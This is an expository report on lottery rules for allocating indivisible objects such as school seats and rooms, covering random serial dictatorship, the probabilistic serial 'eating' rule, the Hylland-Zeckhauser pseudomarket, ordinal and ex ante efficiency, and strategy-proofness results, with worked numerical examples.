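# Rankings or numbers: ordinal and cardinal rules for allocating objects by lottery, and their sensitivity to small misreports

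## The allocation problem and what a rule can ask people to report

Lotteries can allocate indivisible objects, such as school places or dormitory rooms, among people who want the same ones and do not pay for them. The standard problem in economic theory has n people and n objects, and each person receives exactly one object. Budish, Che and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, list lotteries for offices, parking spaces, jury duty, public land in Oklahoma in 1901 and, every year, 50,000 permanent residence visas for the United States. They explain that lotteries are used because the objects cannot be divided and money is unavailable or unwelcome, so almost any assignment made without chance will look unfair to somebody. A lottery can give two people who want the same room a one-half chance each.

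Such a lottery needs a rule, a procedure that turns people's reports about what they want into chances of getting it. Under an ordinal rule, the outcome depends only on how each person ranks the objects. Under a cardinal rule, it can also depend on how strongly people say they prefer one object to another. A cardinal rule can use more information, but strengths of preference are harder to report than rankings, and a small error in reporting them may change the outcome.

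### From a table of probabilities to a draw

A lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each object, that sum to one: with objects a, b and c, the lottery (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) gives a half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each. A sure object is a lottery with probability one on it, such as (0, 1, 0) for b. A random assignment is a table that gives each person a lottery and in which the probabilities for each object also sum to one, since exactly one person must end up with it. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, use this one:

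| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 2/3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The organiser cannot simply let each person draw separately. Persons 1 and 2 would then both win a in two draws out of nine (1/3 × 2/3). What the organiser needs is a single draw among complete sure assignments, and a theorem that Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved independently guarantees that one always exists. Any square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns all sum to one is a weighted average of tables that contain only zeros and ones, and each of those is a sure assignment. For the table above the weights come out like this:

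| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Person 3 gets | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | 1/12 |
| a | c | b | 3/12 |
| b | a | c | 8/12 |

A roll of a twelve-sided die can select a line with the required probabilities. Person 1 gets a on the first two lines, whose total probability is 4/12, equal to the 1/3 in her row.

For bigger tables, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, describe a method that works without listing the sure assignments. The organiser finds a closed loop of positive entries, moving alternately along a row and down a column, and shifts probability around it. In the table above, the four entries for persons 1 and 2 and objects a and b form such a loop. One possible shift takes 1/12 from both person 1's chance of a and person 2's chance of b and adds 1/12 to each of the other two entries, which reduces person 2's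 chance of b to zero. The opposite shift moves 2/3 the other way and gives person 1 object a for certain. The organiser picks the first shift with probability 8/9 and the second with probability 1/9, so the average change in every entry is zero and everyone's overall chances match the original table. Row and column sums stay the same, each step adds at least one zero to the table, and after a few steps only a sure assignment remains. Budish and colleagues extend the theorem to schools with many seats and to some kinds of quota, so the restriction to one object each matters less in practice than it may appear.

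All of this lets a designer work with the table alone and leave the draw until the end.

### Utility numbers and the middle value

A ranking of a, b and c does not settle how a person compares lotteries. Someone who prefers a to b and b to c may or may not take b for sure over a coin toss between a and c. The usual way to fill the gap is expected utility, which attaches a number to each object, v(a), v(b) and v(c), such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence. Independence means that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after the same coin toss mixes each with the same third lottery. Becker and colleagues point out that people violate independence in experiments,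 so expected utility is an assumption about people that can fail.

Suppose a person's numbers for a, b and c are 5, 1 and 0. The coin toss between a and c has an expected value of 2.5 and a sure b has a value of 1, so she takes the coin toss. Doubling the numbers to 10, 2 and 0 makes the comparison 5 against 2. Adding 4 to the original numbers, giving 9, 5 and 4, makes it 6.5 against 5. Multiplying all her numbers by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, never changes how she compares lotteries. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and Hylland and Zeckhauser fix neither. So a person who writes 100 next to an object does not necessarily want it more than a neighbour who writes 5.

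Setting the best object to 1 and the worst to 0 removes the slack. With three objects and the ranking a, b, c, one number is left over, the middle value:

θ = (v(b) − v(c)) / (v(a) − v(c))

For the numbers 9, 5 and 4 this is (5 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 0.2, and 5, 1 and 0 give the same. The middle value also has a direct reading. A person with θ = 0.2 finds b for sure exactly as good as a lottery with a 20 percent chance of a and an 80 percent chance of c. The closer θ is to one, the less she minds getting b in place of a. (With four objects two numbers are left over, and so on up.)

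### Three levels of report

Rules can therefore differ in how much of a person's report they use, and the terms for this often cause confusion. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) separate three levels in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, the working paper behind their *Continuity and incentive compatibility in cardinal mechanisms* (2020).

At the most detailed level, a rule uses the raw numbers, so it may treat 2, 1, 0 differently from 1, 0.5, 0, although both rank every pair of lotteries the same way. Such a rule need not reward exaggeration, as an example from Ehlers and colleagues shows. A person with θ below 1/2 gets the lottery (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and one with θ above 1/2 gets (0, 3/4, 1/4). At exactly θ = 1/2, she gets the second lottery if her best and worst numbers differ by more than 1, and the first lottery otherwise. Both lotteries are worth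 3/8 to her at that point, so she gains nothing by inflating her numbers.

The next level is the ranking of lotteries, which is the information left after normalising the numbers. A scale-free rule uses only this information. With three objects, that means the ranking of the objects and θ, so the rule treats 5, 1, 0 and 9, 5, 4 alike but can treat 5, 4, 0 differently. A scale-free rule may therefore be cardinal. The best-known example is Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudomarket, in which people spend equal budgets of artificial money on probabilities of getting objects.

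The last level is the ranking of sure objects, such as a over b over c. The numbers 5, 1, 0 and 5, 4, 0 give the same ranking. An ordinal rule uses only this ranking. This report uses "ordinal" only in this sense, but Ehlers and colleagues call scale-free rules "vNM-ordinal" and rules that use only the ranking of objects "strongly ordinal." Every ordinal rule is scale-free, but many scale-free rules are not ordinal.

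### Three people with the same ranking

Take three people who all rank a over b over c and whose numbers, after normalising, are these:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Hylland and Zeckhauser used almost the same example, with 0.1 in place of 0.2. An ordinal rule receives three identical reports, so if it treats them identically, it must give everyone (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This is worth 0.4 to persons 1 and 2 and 0.6 to person 3. If person 3 instead gets b for sure and the other two toss a coin for a, the values rise to 0.5 for persons 1 and 2 and 0.8 for person 3.

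A random assignment is ex ante efficient if, before the draw, no other random assignment would give someone higher expected utility and no one lower. The coin toss showed that the equal split is not ex ante efficient. It does meet a weaker condition, ex post efficiency, which requires that no exchange of objects after the draw would benefit everyone involved. Whoever holds a will not swap it for anything, and whoever holds b will swap it only for a, so no such exchange exists.

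Stochastic dominance lies between the two and suits someone who knows only the rankings. One lottery dominates another if it is better for every set of utility numbers that fits the person's ranking. This can be checked by adding up the probabilities from the top of the ranking. For the ranking a, b, c, the lottery (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) dominates (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) because it gives a higher chance of a (1/2 against 1/3) and a higher chance of a or b (3/4 against 2/3). Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2025), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, state that this check is equivalent to the definition. They also state that when neither lottery dominates, some numbers that fit the ranking favour one and some favour the other. This is true of the coin toss (1/2, 0, 1/2) and the sure object (0, 1, 0). Person 1 prefers the coin toss and person 3 prefers b, but this difference can't be seen from their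 rankings.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, define a random assignment as ordinally efficient if no other random assignment gives everyone whose lottery changes a stochastically dominant one. Suppose person 1 ranks a first and b second, person 2 ranks b first and a second, and each has a one-half chance of a and a one-half chance of b, while a third person gets c. This assignment is not ordinally efficient, because giving a to person 1 and b to person 2 would improve both their lotteries and leave the third person's unchanged. If all three people instead rank a first, b second and c third, the equal split is ordinally efficient. Nobody can get a higher chance of a unless somebody else gets a lower one, and the same is true of the combined chance of a or b, so any change leaves at least one person without a dominant lottery. Bogomolnaia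 and Moulin place ordinal efficiency between ex ante efficiency, which implies it, and ex post efficiency, which it implies.

### Truthful reports

A rule is strategy-proof if no one can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. A rule that asks only for rankings may not be strategy-proof. Hylland and Zeckhauser describe how Harvard assigned first-year students to residential houses in 1977. The college put the students in a random order, filled places from first choices, and only then turned to second choices. A student whose favourite house was popular could do better by listing a less popular second choice first, and administrators believed that many students did this.

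People can misreport their utilities by mistake as well as by lying. Continuity within a ranking requires that small changes in one person's normalised utilities produce only small changes in the assignment, as long as her ranking stays the same. The rule with the cut-off at θ = 1/2 violates this requirement because a person who reports 0.499 gets b with probability 1/4, while one who reports 0.501 gets it with probability 3/4. Ordinal rules satisfy it because their assignments depend only on rankings.

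### Why chance reopens the question

If a strategy-proof rule uses no lotteries, the intensities a person reports cannot affect which object she herself receives. Ehlers and colleagues give the argument in a footnote. Suppose that, with everyone else's report fixed, she receives different objects when she reports two sets of numbers with the same ranking. She prefers the same one of these two objects under both sets. If her true numbers led to the worse object, she could get the better one by reporting the other set, so the rule would not be strategy-proof.

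The argument covers only her own object. For example, a rule could always give person 1 her favourite, then let person 2 choose before person 3 if person 1 reported θ below 1/2, and after person 3 otherwise. Nobody can gain by lying, because person 1 always gets her favourite and the other two cannot influence their order. The outcome still depends on the number person 1 reports. To exclude such cases, the rule must also be non-bossy, meaning that if a change in one person's report leaves her own lottery unchanged, it leaves everyone else's unchanged too. A strategy-proof, non-bossy rule without randomness is ordinal throughout.

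Once the rule hands out lotteries, the first step of the argument fails. It needed one of the two outcomes to be better under every set of numbers that fits the ranking, and two lotteries may not stand in that relation. Ehlers and colleagues give a formula that exploits the opening. A person who ranks a over b over c and reports θ receives

- a with probability 1/2 − θ²/4,
- b with probability θ/2,
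- c with probability 1/2 − θ/2 + θ²/4.

The formula gives (0.49, 0.10, 0.41) at θ = 0.2 and (0.34, 0.40, 0.26) at θ = 0.8. A person with true value θ who reports θ′ loses (θ − θ′)²/4 in expected utility, so persons 1 and 3 would each lose 0.09 by posing as the other. The formula is cardinal and continuous in θ, and telling the truth is always best.

It describes only one person's lottery, however. When her reported θ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, her probability of getting b rises by 0.30, so the other two together lose 0.30 of b and gain 0.15 of a and 0.15 of c. They also report middle values, and the theorems about lotteries concern whether a complete rule can make such exchanges efficiently without giving any of the three a reason to lie.

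## Running a lottery on rankings alone

### Picking in a random order

The simplest complete rule, random serial dictatorship (also called random priority), asks each person only to rank the objects. The organiser puts the people in a random order, with every order equally likely, and each person in turn gets their favourite of the objects left. Universities use the rule to assign housing, and cities use it to assign school places. Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, say the rule is popular partly because participants can see exactly how the lottery works.

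A person's report affects neither her place in the order nor what the people ahead of her take. It only decides which of the remaining objects she gets, so she can do no better than report her true ranking, which makes the rule strategy-proof. The rule is also ex post efficient, because after the draw each person would want to swap only with someone who chose before her, so no trade could benefit everyone involved.

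Before the draw, however, the rule can give everyone a worse lottery than necessary. Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, use an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin in which persons 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, d and persons 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. What person 1 gets depends on her place in the order:

- If she is first, she gets a.
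- If she is second, she gets a when person 3 or 4 went first (probability 2/3) and b when person 2 did (probability 1/3).
- If she is third, a and b are gone and she gets c.
- If she is fourth, she gets c when person 3 or 4 was third (probability 2/3) and d when person 2 was.

Each place has probability 1/4, so her chance of a is 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

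| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2, random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Persons 3 and 4, random serial dictatorship | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Persons 1 and 2, after trading | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Persons 3 and 4, after trading | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Person 1 has a 1/12 chance of b, which person 3 likes better than a, and person 3 has a 1/12 chance of a, which person 1 likes better than b. They can swap these chances, and also swap person 1's chance of d for person 3's chance of c. Persons 2 and 4 can do the same, which gives the last two rows. Person 1's chance of getting a rises from 5/12 to 1/2, her chance of getting a or b stays at 1/2, and her chance of getting a, b or c rises from 11/12 to 1. Her new lottery therefore dominates the old one. The same is true for the other three, so all four people gain, whatever their utility numbers.

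Ex post efficiency does not rule this out because the two mistakes never happen in the same draw. Person 1 gets b only when she and person 2 have the first two places, and person 3 gets a only when he and person 4 do. Once the organiser has drawn the order, whoever got the wrong object has nobody to swap with.

### Eating at equal speed

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's probabilistic serial rule avoids the waste. It treats each object as a cake that holds one unit of probability. From time 0 to time 1, everyone eats one unit per unit of time, starting with her favourite object. When an object runs out, the people eating it move to their best remaining object. The share of an object that a person has eaten by time 1 is her probability of getting it. In the four-person example, persons 1 and 2 eat a while persons 3 and 4 eat b. Both objects run out at time 1/2, and then persons 1 and 2 eat c while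 persons 3 and 4 eat d. This gives the last two rows of the table, and the organiser can then draw a sure assignment with those probabilities.

If people report truthfully, the eating rule is always ordinally efficient. Che and Kojima's version of the argument starts from the fact that a trade that helps everyone involved needs a ring of people, each with some chance of an object that the next person prefers to their own. In the smallest ring, one person has some chance of b but prefers a, and another has some chance of a but prefers b. Under the eating rule, a person who prefers a to b starts eating b only after a has run out. A ring would therefore require each object to run out before the next, and so before itself, which is impossible. Under random serial dictatorship, a runs out before b in some draws and after b in others, so rings can form.

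The eating rule is also envy-free, meaning that each person's lottery is at least as good for her as anyone else's, under any utility numbers that fit her ranking. She eats only her top two objects until both have run out, so nobody can collect more of the two combined, and the same is true of her top three, top four and so on.

The rule is not strategy-proof. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model* (Dasgupta and Mishra, 2021) shows this with a three-person example. Persons 1 and 3 rank c, a, b, and person 2 ranks a, b, c. If person 1 tells the truth, she and person 3 finish c at time 1/2, all three share what is left of a, and she gets c, a and b with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. If she instead claims to rank a first and c second, she shares a with person 2 until time 1/2, then shares the remaining half of c with person 3, and gets c, a and b with probabilities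 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The lie lowers her chance of getting c but raises her chance of getting c or a from 2/3 to 3/4. If she values c at 1, a at θ and b at 0, her expected value is 1/2 + θ/6 from the truth and 1/4 + θ/2 from the lie, so she gains by lying if θ is above 3/4.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that the eating rule does satisfy a weaker condition. As long as nobody is indifferent between objects, no lie can produce a lottery that dominates the truthful one. Any lie that changes the liar's lottery therefore lowers their chance of getting one of their top k objects, for some k.

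An organiser can also mix the two rules. Mennle and Seuken (2013), in *Hybrid Mechanisms*, study a rule that gives weight β to the eating rule's probabilities and 1 − β to those of random serial dictatorship. In the three-person example, both rules give person 1 the same lottery when she is truthful, and under random serial dictatorship her lie only swaps her chances of c and a. Under the mixture, the lie helps her only if θ is above 1 − β/4, so an even mix raises the threshold from 3/4 to 7/8. More generally, Mennle and Seuken prove that an organiser who gives up truthfulness only for people who find some pair of objects nearly equal can always include some share of the eating rule. When one of the two original rules dominates the other, the mixture lies between them in efficiency.

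### Why four people are too many

A mixture is a compromise, and Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that some compromise is unavoidable. With four or more people, no ordinal rule is strategy-proof, ordinally efficient and treats equals equally, meaning that people with the same ranking get the same lottery.

Mennle and Seuken (2020), in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*, give a proof that uses only two consequences of strategy-proofness. If a person swaps two neighbouring objects in her ranking, her chance of getting each object above the pair must stay the same, and so must her chance of getting each object below it. Otherwise a person with one of the two rankings would, for some utility numbers, gain by reporting the other.

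The proof compares two situations. In both, persons 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d and person 4 ranks a, d, b, c. Person 3 ranks a, b, d, c in situation A and b, a, d, c in situation B. Her two rankings differ only in the order of the top two objects, so her chance of getting c must be the same in both situations.

To find it in situation A, start with four people who all rank a, b, c, d. Equal treatment gives everyone 1/4 of everything.

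1. Person 4 moves d above c. Her chances of a and b stay at 1/4. She cannot keep any c, because the others hold some d and would gladly trade, so she has 1/2 of d.
2. She moves d above b as well. Her chances of a and c stay at 1/4 and 0, and the same trading argument turns her b into d, which gives her 3/4 of d. The other three now have 1/4 of a and 1/3 of b each.
3. Person 3 moves d above c. She keeps 1/4 of a and 1/3 of b, which leaves 5/12 for c and d. Person 4 still has 3/4 of d, so at most 1/4 of d is available and person 3 must hold some c. Persons 1 and 2 then cannot hold any d, or they would trade it for her c. She gets the remaining 1/4 of d and exactly 1/6 of c.

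In situation B, person 3 puts b first, so her 1/4 of a and 1/3 of b from the second step become 7/12 of b, again leaving 5/12 for c and d. Person 4 has a 1/3 chance of a, since person 3 no longer competes for it, and no chance of b, which leaves her 2/3 for c and d. Together they have 13/12 for c and d. Persons 1 and 2 again hold no d, so persons 3 and 4 get all of it, which leaves them only 1/12 for c. Person 3's chance of c is therefore at most 1/12, but it should be 1/6.

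The contradiction remains when there are more people, because each additional person can come with an additional object that only she wants. It does not arise with three people, because ex post and ordinal efficiency then coincide and random serial dictatorship satisfies all the requirements.

The eating rule satisfies the condition on objects ranked above a swapped pair but violates the condition on objects ranked below it. In Dasgupta and Mishra's example, person 1 swapped c and a at the top of her ranking, and her chance of getting b, which she ranked below both, fell from 1/3 to 1/4.

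Several papers try to avoid the impossibility by restricting what people may want or believe. This works in one special case, where everyone prefers earlier time slots to later ones and reports only a deadline. The eating rule is then strategy-proof, and it is the only rule that meets all three requirements. But *A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* (Sethuraman and Ye, 2014) shows that the impossibility returns, again for four or more people, if people who agree on the order may also be indifferent between neighbouring slots.

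When people can be indifferent between objects, someone can gain by misreporting even with only three people. Katta and Sethuraman consider a person who likes a and b equally and c least, another who ranks a, b, c, and a third who ranks a, c, b. Only one assignment is both ordinally efficient and envy-free, and it gives the first person a 3/4 chance of getting a or b. If she pretends to prefer a to b, again only one assignment qualifies, and her chance rises to 5/6, with no loss to offset the gain.

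Dasgupta and Mishra change the assumed beliefs instead. If a person considers all rankings by the others equally likely, her average lottery from telling the truth under the eating rule dominates her average lottery from any lie. But the impossibility holds again if truth-telling must also be best for all beliefs close to a given one.

An organiser who settles for ex post efficiency can use random serial dictatorship. Economists long conjectured that it was the only strategy-proof, ex post efficient rule that treats equals equally, but Heo and colleagues report that Basteck and Ehlers found a counterexample in 2025.

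### Many copies of each object

The comparison changes for schools because each has many identical seats. Che and Kojima keep the number of schools fixed and let the number of seats at each grow along with the number of students. They also give a new description of random serial dictatorship, in which each person draws a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and takes their favorite remaining object on arrival. This gives the same probabilities as drawing a random order.

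Both rules now use up the seats over the same stretch of time. Suppose 10,000 students rank school a first. In the first tenth of the time, each of them eats a tenth of a seat under the eating rule, for a total of 1,000 seats. Under random serial dictatorship, about 1,000 of them arrive and take one seat each. The share of students who arrive in that time varies little from draw to draw when there are thousands of them, though it would vary a lot with only a handful. Each school therefore fills up at nearly the same moment under both rules, and these moments determine everyone's probabilities.

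In the limit, random serial dictatorship and the eating rule coincide, so the first becomes ordinally efficient and the second becomes strategy-proof. Che and Kojima cite Parag Pathak's comparison of the rules on data for about 8,000 students in New York City. Many students got a better lottery from the eating rule, but the difference was small.

Che and Kojima note two limits to their result. If random serial dictatorship is ordinally inefficient in a small market, it remains so however many times the market is replicated, although the inefficiency shrinks. The result also requires the number of copies of each object to grow. If two objects have only one copy each, the probabilities can stay at 5/12 and 1/12 however large the market becomes, even though the people who want those objects become a negligible share of the total.

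Uncertainty about demand is a more serious problem. Suppose schools a and b are equally likely to be the more popular one, 60 percent of students prefer whichever it is, and the two schools together have seats for half of the students. Under either rule, a student who knows only her own ranking expects a 9/20 chance of her favourite school and a 1/20 chance of the other, however large the market. Another assignment would give every student a 1/2 chance of her favourite. Che and Kojima prove that with such uncertainty no rule is both strategy-proof and ordinally efficient, even in the limit as the market grows.

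Liu and Pycia (2012), in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets*, extend the equivalence beyond these two rules. Their result covers ordinal rules under which a small fraction of people cannot change anyone else's lottery much. If two such rules treat equals equally and are close to strategy-proof and ordinally efficient in large markets, their assignments converge as the market grows.

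The informal argument is based on envy. In a large market, a person who reports someone else's ranking gets nearly the same lottery as that person. If lying does not benefit her, she cannot envy that person by preferring the other lottery to her own. When many people hold each possible ranking, no envy and ordinal efficiency together imply that each object has a single run-out time, and only the eating rule satisfies this. A designer who has only rankings in a large market therefore has little left to choose except convenience, unless she drops one of the requirements.

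### Efficient for some numbers or for all

All of these results use ordinal efficiency as the standard for judging the assignment, and Heo and colleagues question whether it is the right one. An ordinally efficient assignment is ex ante efficient for some utilities that fit the rankings, but the people in the lottery may have different utilities. For instance, the equal split among three people with the same ranking is ex ante efficient if they all have the same middle value, but not for the earlier trio with middle values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8.

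Heo and colleagues therefore call the usual notion "ambiguous efficiency" and propose unambiguous efficiency, under which an assignment must be ex ante efficient for every set of numbers that fits the rankings. Equivalently, any change must give at least one person a lottery that her old one stochastically dominates. The test does not rely on expected utility and works for any preferences over lotteries that respect stochastic dominance.

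An unambiguously efficient rule cannot always treat people with the same ranking equally, even if it doesn't have to encourage truthful reports. Heo and colleagues show that in an unambiguously efficient assignment, two people can never both have a chance of the same three objects. If they rank the three alike, one could trade some of their chances of the best and worst objects for some of the other's chance of the middle one, and both would gain for some values consistent with their ranking. If they rank them differently, they can swap chances of two objects they rank in opposite order. When three people rank three objects the same way, equal treatment requires giving each person an equal chance of every object, so the assignment is not unambiguously efficient.

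This could count against either the new standard or equal treatment. Heo and colleagues point out that equal treatment by ranking is itself demanding, because it requires the same lottery for people who may feel very differently about the middle object. The resulting welfare loss can be severe, as the section on losses explains. But an organiser usually turns to a lottery for fairness, and under the weaker notion she can at least still use the eating rule. Katta and Sethuraman consider ordinal efficiency perhaps the most meaningful standard for a rule that uses only rankings.

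The two standards also limit how much an organiser can randomise the order in a serial dictatorship. Harless and Phan showed in 2022 that the lottery stays ordinally efficient if she shuffles three adjacent people in the order and fixes everyone else's place. Heo and colleagues prove that she can shuffle only two people to keep it unambiguously efficient.

Adding strategy-proofness leads to rules that Heo and colleagues call hierarchies of monarchies and diarchies. At each step, such a rule selects either one person, the monarch, who takes the best of what is left, or two people, the diarchs, who toss a weighted coin to decide who picks first. If earlier steps have left only part of some object's probability, the next step must be a monarchy, and the monarch takes the best lottery available from the remaining probabilities. Who comes next may depend on who has already had a turn and on whether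 they received sure objects or lotteries.

In one of their examples, five people share the objects a, b, c, d and e. Persons 1 and 2 both rank a first, so they toss a coin for it, weighted two to one in favour of person 2. Person 1's second choice is e and person 2's is b, so person 1 gets a with probability 1/3 and e with probability 2/3, while person 2 gets a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. Person 5 ranks b, a, c, e, d and gets b with the remaining probability of 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. Person 4 ranks a, e, b, c, d and gets e with the remaining probability of 1/3 and c with probability 2/3. Only d is left for person 3, who ranked it last. For these rankings, the procedure amounts to a serial dictatorship in the order 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 if person 1 wins the toss, or 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 if person 2 wins.

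Heo and colleagues prove that a rule is of this kind exactly when it is unambiguously efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy and meets two further conditions. First, it must be neutral, meaning that renaming the objects changes only their names in the outcome. Second, a person who reorders only the objects she ranks below a must not change anyone's chance of getting a. With three people the second condition is unnecessary, and the rules reduce to serial dictatorships in which at most two neighbours in the order toss a coin. Nobody knows yet whether the condition is also unnecessary for larger groups. Allowing three people to draw lots at a step would keep the rule strategy-proof and ordinally efficient, but not unambiguously efficient.

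## Running a lottery on reported numbers

The three people in the earlier example have middle values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. A cardinal rule can use these numbers to tell person 3 from the other two, which an ordinal rule cannot do, but it must turn the reported numbers into chances without rewarding people for misreporting.

### Buying chances with artificial money

Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudomarket does this by simulating a market in probabilities.

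1. Each person reports a utility number for every object.
2. The organiser gives each person a budget of 1 in artificial money, which has no use outside the rule.
3. The organiser sets a price for each object. At a price of 2, a 40 percent chance of the object costs 0.8. For each person, the organiser then finds the lottery with the highest expected value that her budget can buy, and picks the cheapest one if several tie.
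4. The organiser looks for prices at which people's chances of each object add up to exactly one. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such prices always exist and that the lowest can always be zero, so everyone can afford some lottery.
5. The organiser draws a sure assignment with the resulting probabilities.

Hylland and Zeckhauser considered letting participants buy chances at announced prices, but each person would then have to work out her best lottery again after every price change. Instead, participants report a list of numbers, and the organiser uses it to do this calculation for them.

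In their example, 21 people share three positions, A, B and C, with seven places each. The market clears at prices of 10/7 for A, 8/7 for B and zero for C. Ten people buy a 7/10 chance of A and eight buy a 7/8 chance of B, and all of them get C otherwise. The three people who like C best get it for sure. Six of the 21 rank A first, B second and C third. Five of them buy chances of A. The sixth values B at 0.86, so a 7/8 chance of B is worth 0.75 to her and a 7/10 chance of A only 0.70, and she buys B.

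Nobody envies anyone else's lottery, because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so each person could have bought any lottery that another person got. Everyone also does at least as well as with an equal chance of every object. With n people and n objects, total spending equals the sum of the prices and cannot exceed the total budget of n, so the average price is at most 1 and everyone can buy the equal lottery.

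The assignment is also ex ante efficient. Any lottery that a person likes better than her own costs more than her budget, or the organiser would have bought it for her. Any lottery that she likes equally well costs at least as much as her own, because the organiser bought the cheapest of the best lotteries she could afford. An assignment that made someone better off and nobody worse off would therefore cost more in total. This is impossible, because every random assignment hands out one unit of each object, so all of them cost the same.

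The proof needs the rule about ties. Suppose one person likes a and b equally and another prefers a. At prices of 2 for a and 0 for b, the second person can afford half of a, and the market would clear if the first took the other half. That would be wasteful, because the first person would be just as happy with b. The tie rule makes her take b, so the price of a can fall to 1 and the second person gets a for sure.

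### One market, two outcomes

For the trio, suppose first that the prices of a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0. A person who spends everything on a gets it with probability 1/2 and c otherwise, which is worth 0.5. A person who spends everything on b gets it for sure, which is worth θ. Persons 1 and 2 therefore each choose a 1/2 chance of a and a 1/2 chance of c, and person 3 chooses b. The probabilities for each object add up to one, so the market clears.

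It also clears at prices of 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Now b for sure costs only half the budget, and a person can spend the rest on exchanging some of her chance of b for a chance of a. The best candidates are (0.4, 0, 0.6), which is worth 0.4 to everyone, and (0.25, 0.75, 0), which is worth 0.25 + 0.75θ. Person 3 prefers the second, which is worth 0.85 to her. For persons 1 and 2, both lotteries are worth 0.4, and so is any mixture of them. If each of these two puts weight 5/6 on the first lottery and 1/6 on the second, she gets (0.375, 0.125, 0.5). The chances of a then add up to 0.375 + 0.375 + 0.25 = 1, those of b to 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.75 = 1, and those of c to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

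| Prices of a, b, c | Persons 1 and 2 each get | Person 3 gets | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 |
| 2.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.375, 0.125, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.85 |

With c free, no other prices clear this market. Both outcomes are ex ante efficient and free of envy, but persons 1 and 2 prefer the first and person 3 prefers the second. In the second, persons 1 and 2 get only the 0.4 they would get from the equal split, so person 3 gets the whole gain. The rule must therefore specify which equilibrium to select, as well as requiring that prices clear the market. Even then, the prices may not determine the allocation. At the second set of prices, the market would still clear if person 1 took more of b and person 2 took less, so the organiser also needs an instruction to treat the two alike.

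One way to choose among equilibria is to pick the one that scores highest on some measure of welfare. Eraslan, Fox and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice*, propose two measures: the sum of people's normalised expected values, and the product of their gains over a random place. The first outcome here scores higher on both. Its sum is 1.8, against 1.65 for the second, and its product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, against zero. Even with a selection rule, a small change in person 3's θ can change the outcome the organiser announces, as the section on small misreports shows.

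### Gaining from a false number

Hylland and Zeckhauser knew that their rule was not strategy-proof. In their example, three people all prefer a to b and b to c. On a scale where a is worth 1 and c is worth 0, they value b at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. If all three report truthfully, the prices of a, b and c are 1.875, 1.125 and 0. The first person buys an 8/9 chance of b, and the third buys an 8/15 chance of a. The second gets the remaining 7/15 chance of a and 1/9 chance of b, which is worth 0.533 to her.

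The market can clear only if she will take this mixture, so she must appear indifferent between spending on a and spending on b. She does when the price of b divided by the price of a equals her reported middle value, so her report sets the relative price. If she claims 0.775 (the square root of 0.6, which is her best lie), the price of b rises to 1.31 and the price of a falls to 1.69. The first person can now buy less b, and the third person buys more a. She ends up with 0.41 of a and 0.24 of b, which her true numbers value at 0.550. She has given up about 0.06 of a for 0.125 of b, which benefits her because she values b at 0.6.

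Only people who have more than one best lottery at the market prices can change those prices with a small lie. According to Hylland and Zeckhauser, there are at most n − 2 such people, where n is the number of kinds of object, barring coincidences such as two people reporting identical numbers. In their 21-person example, everyone has a single best lottery, so nobody can do this.

A larger market can remove it too. Suppose there are ten people of each of the three kinds and ten copies of each object. If one person whose middle value is 0.6 overstates it, the nine others like her are still indifferent at the old prices and can take whatever she gives up. The prices don't change, and she gets an 8/9 chance of b, which is worth 0.533 to her, the same as she would get by reporting truthfully.

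Hylland and Zeckhauser conjectured that the gain from lying generally disappears as the market grows, and He, Miralles and colleagues (2017) proved it in *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities*, under a regularity condition that keeps the clearing prices well defined. A single report then hardly affects the prices, and at fixed prices the organiser buys each person her best lottery if she has told the truth. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish had proved a similar result earlier, but it required equal budgets and a limited number of different utility reports.

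He and colleagues also adapt the rule to schools that give some students priority. Each school has a cut-off priority group. Students above that group pay nothing for a seat, students below it cannot buy one at any price, and students in it pay the market price. Reported numbers then replace the random draw that school districts usually run to break ties within a priority group.

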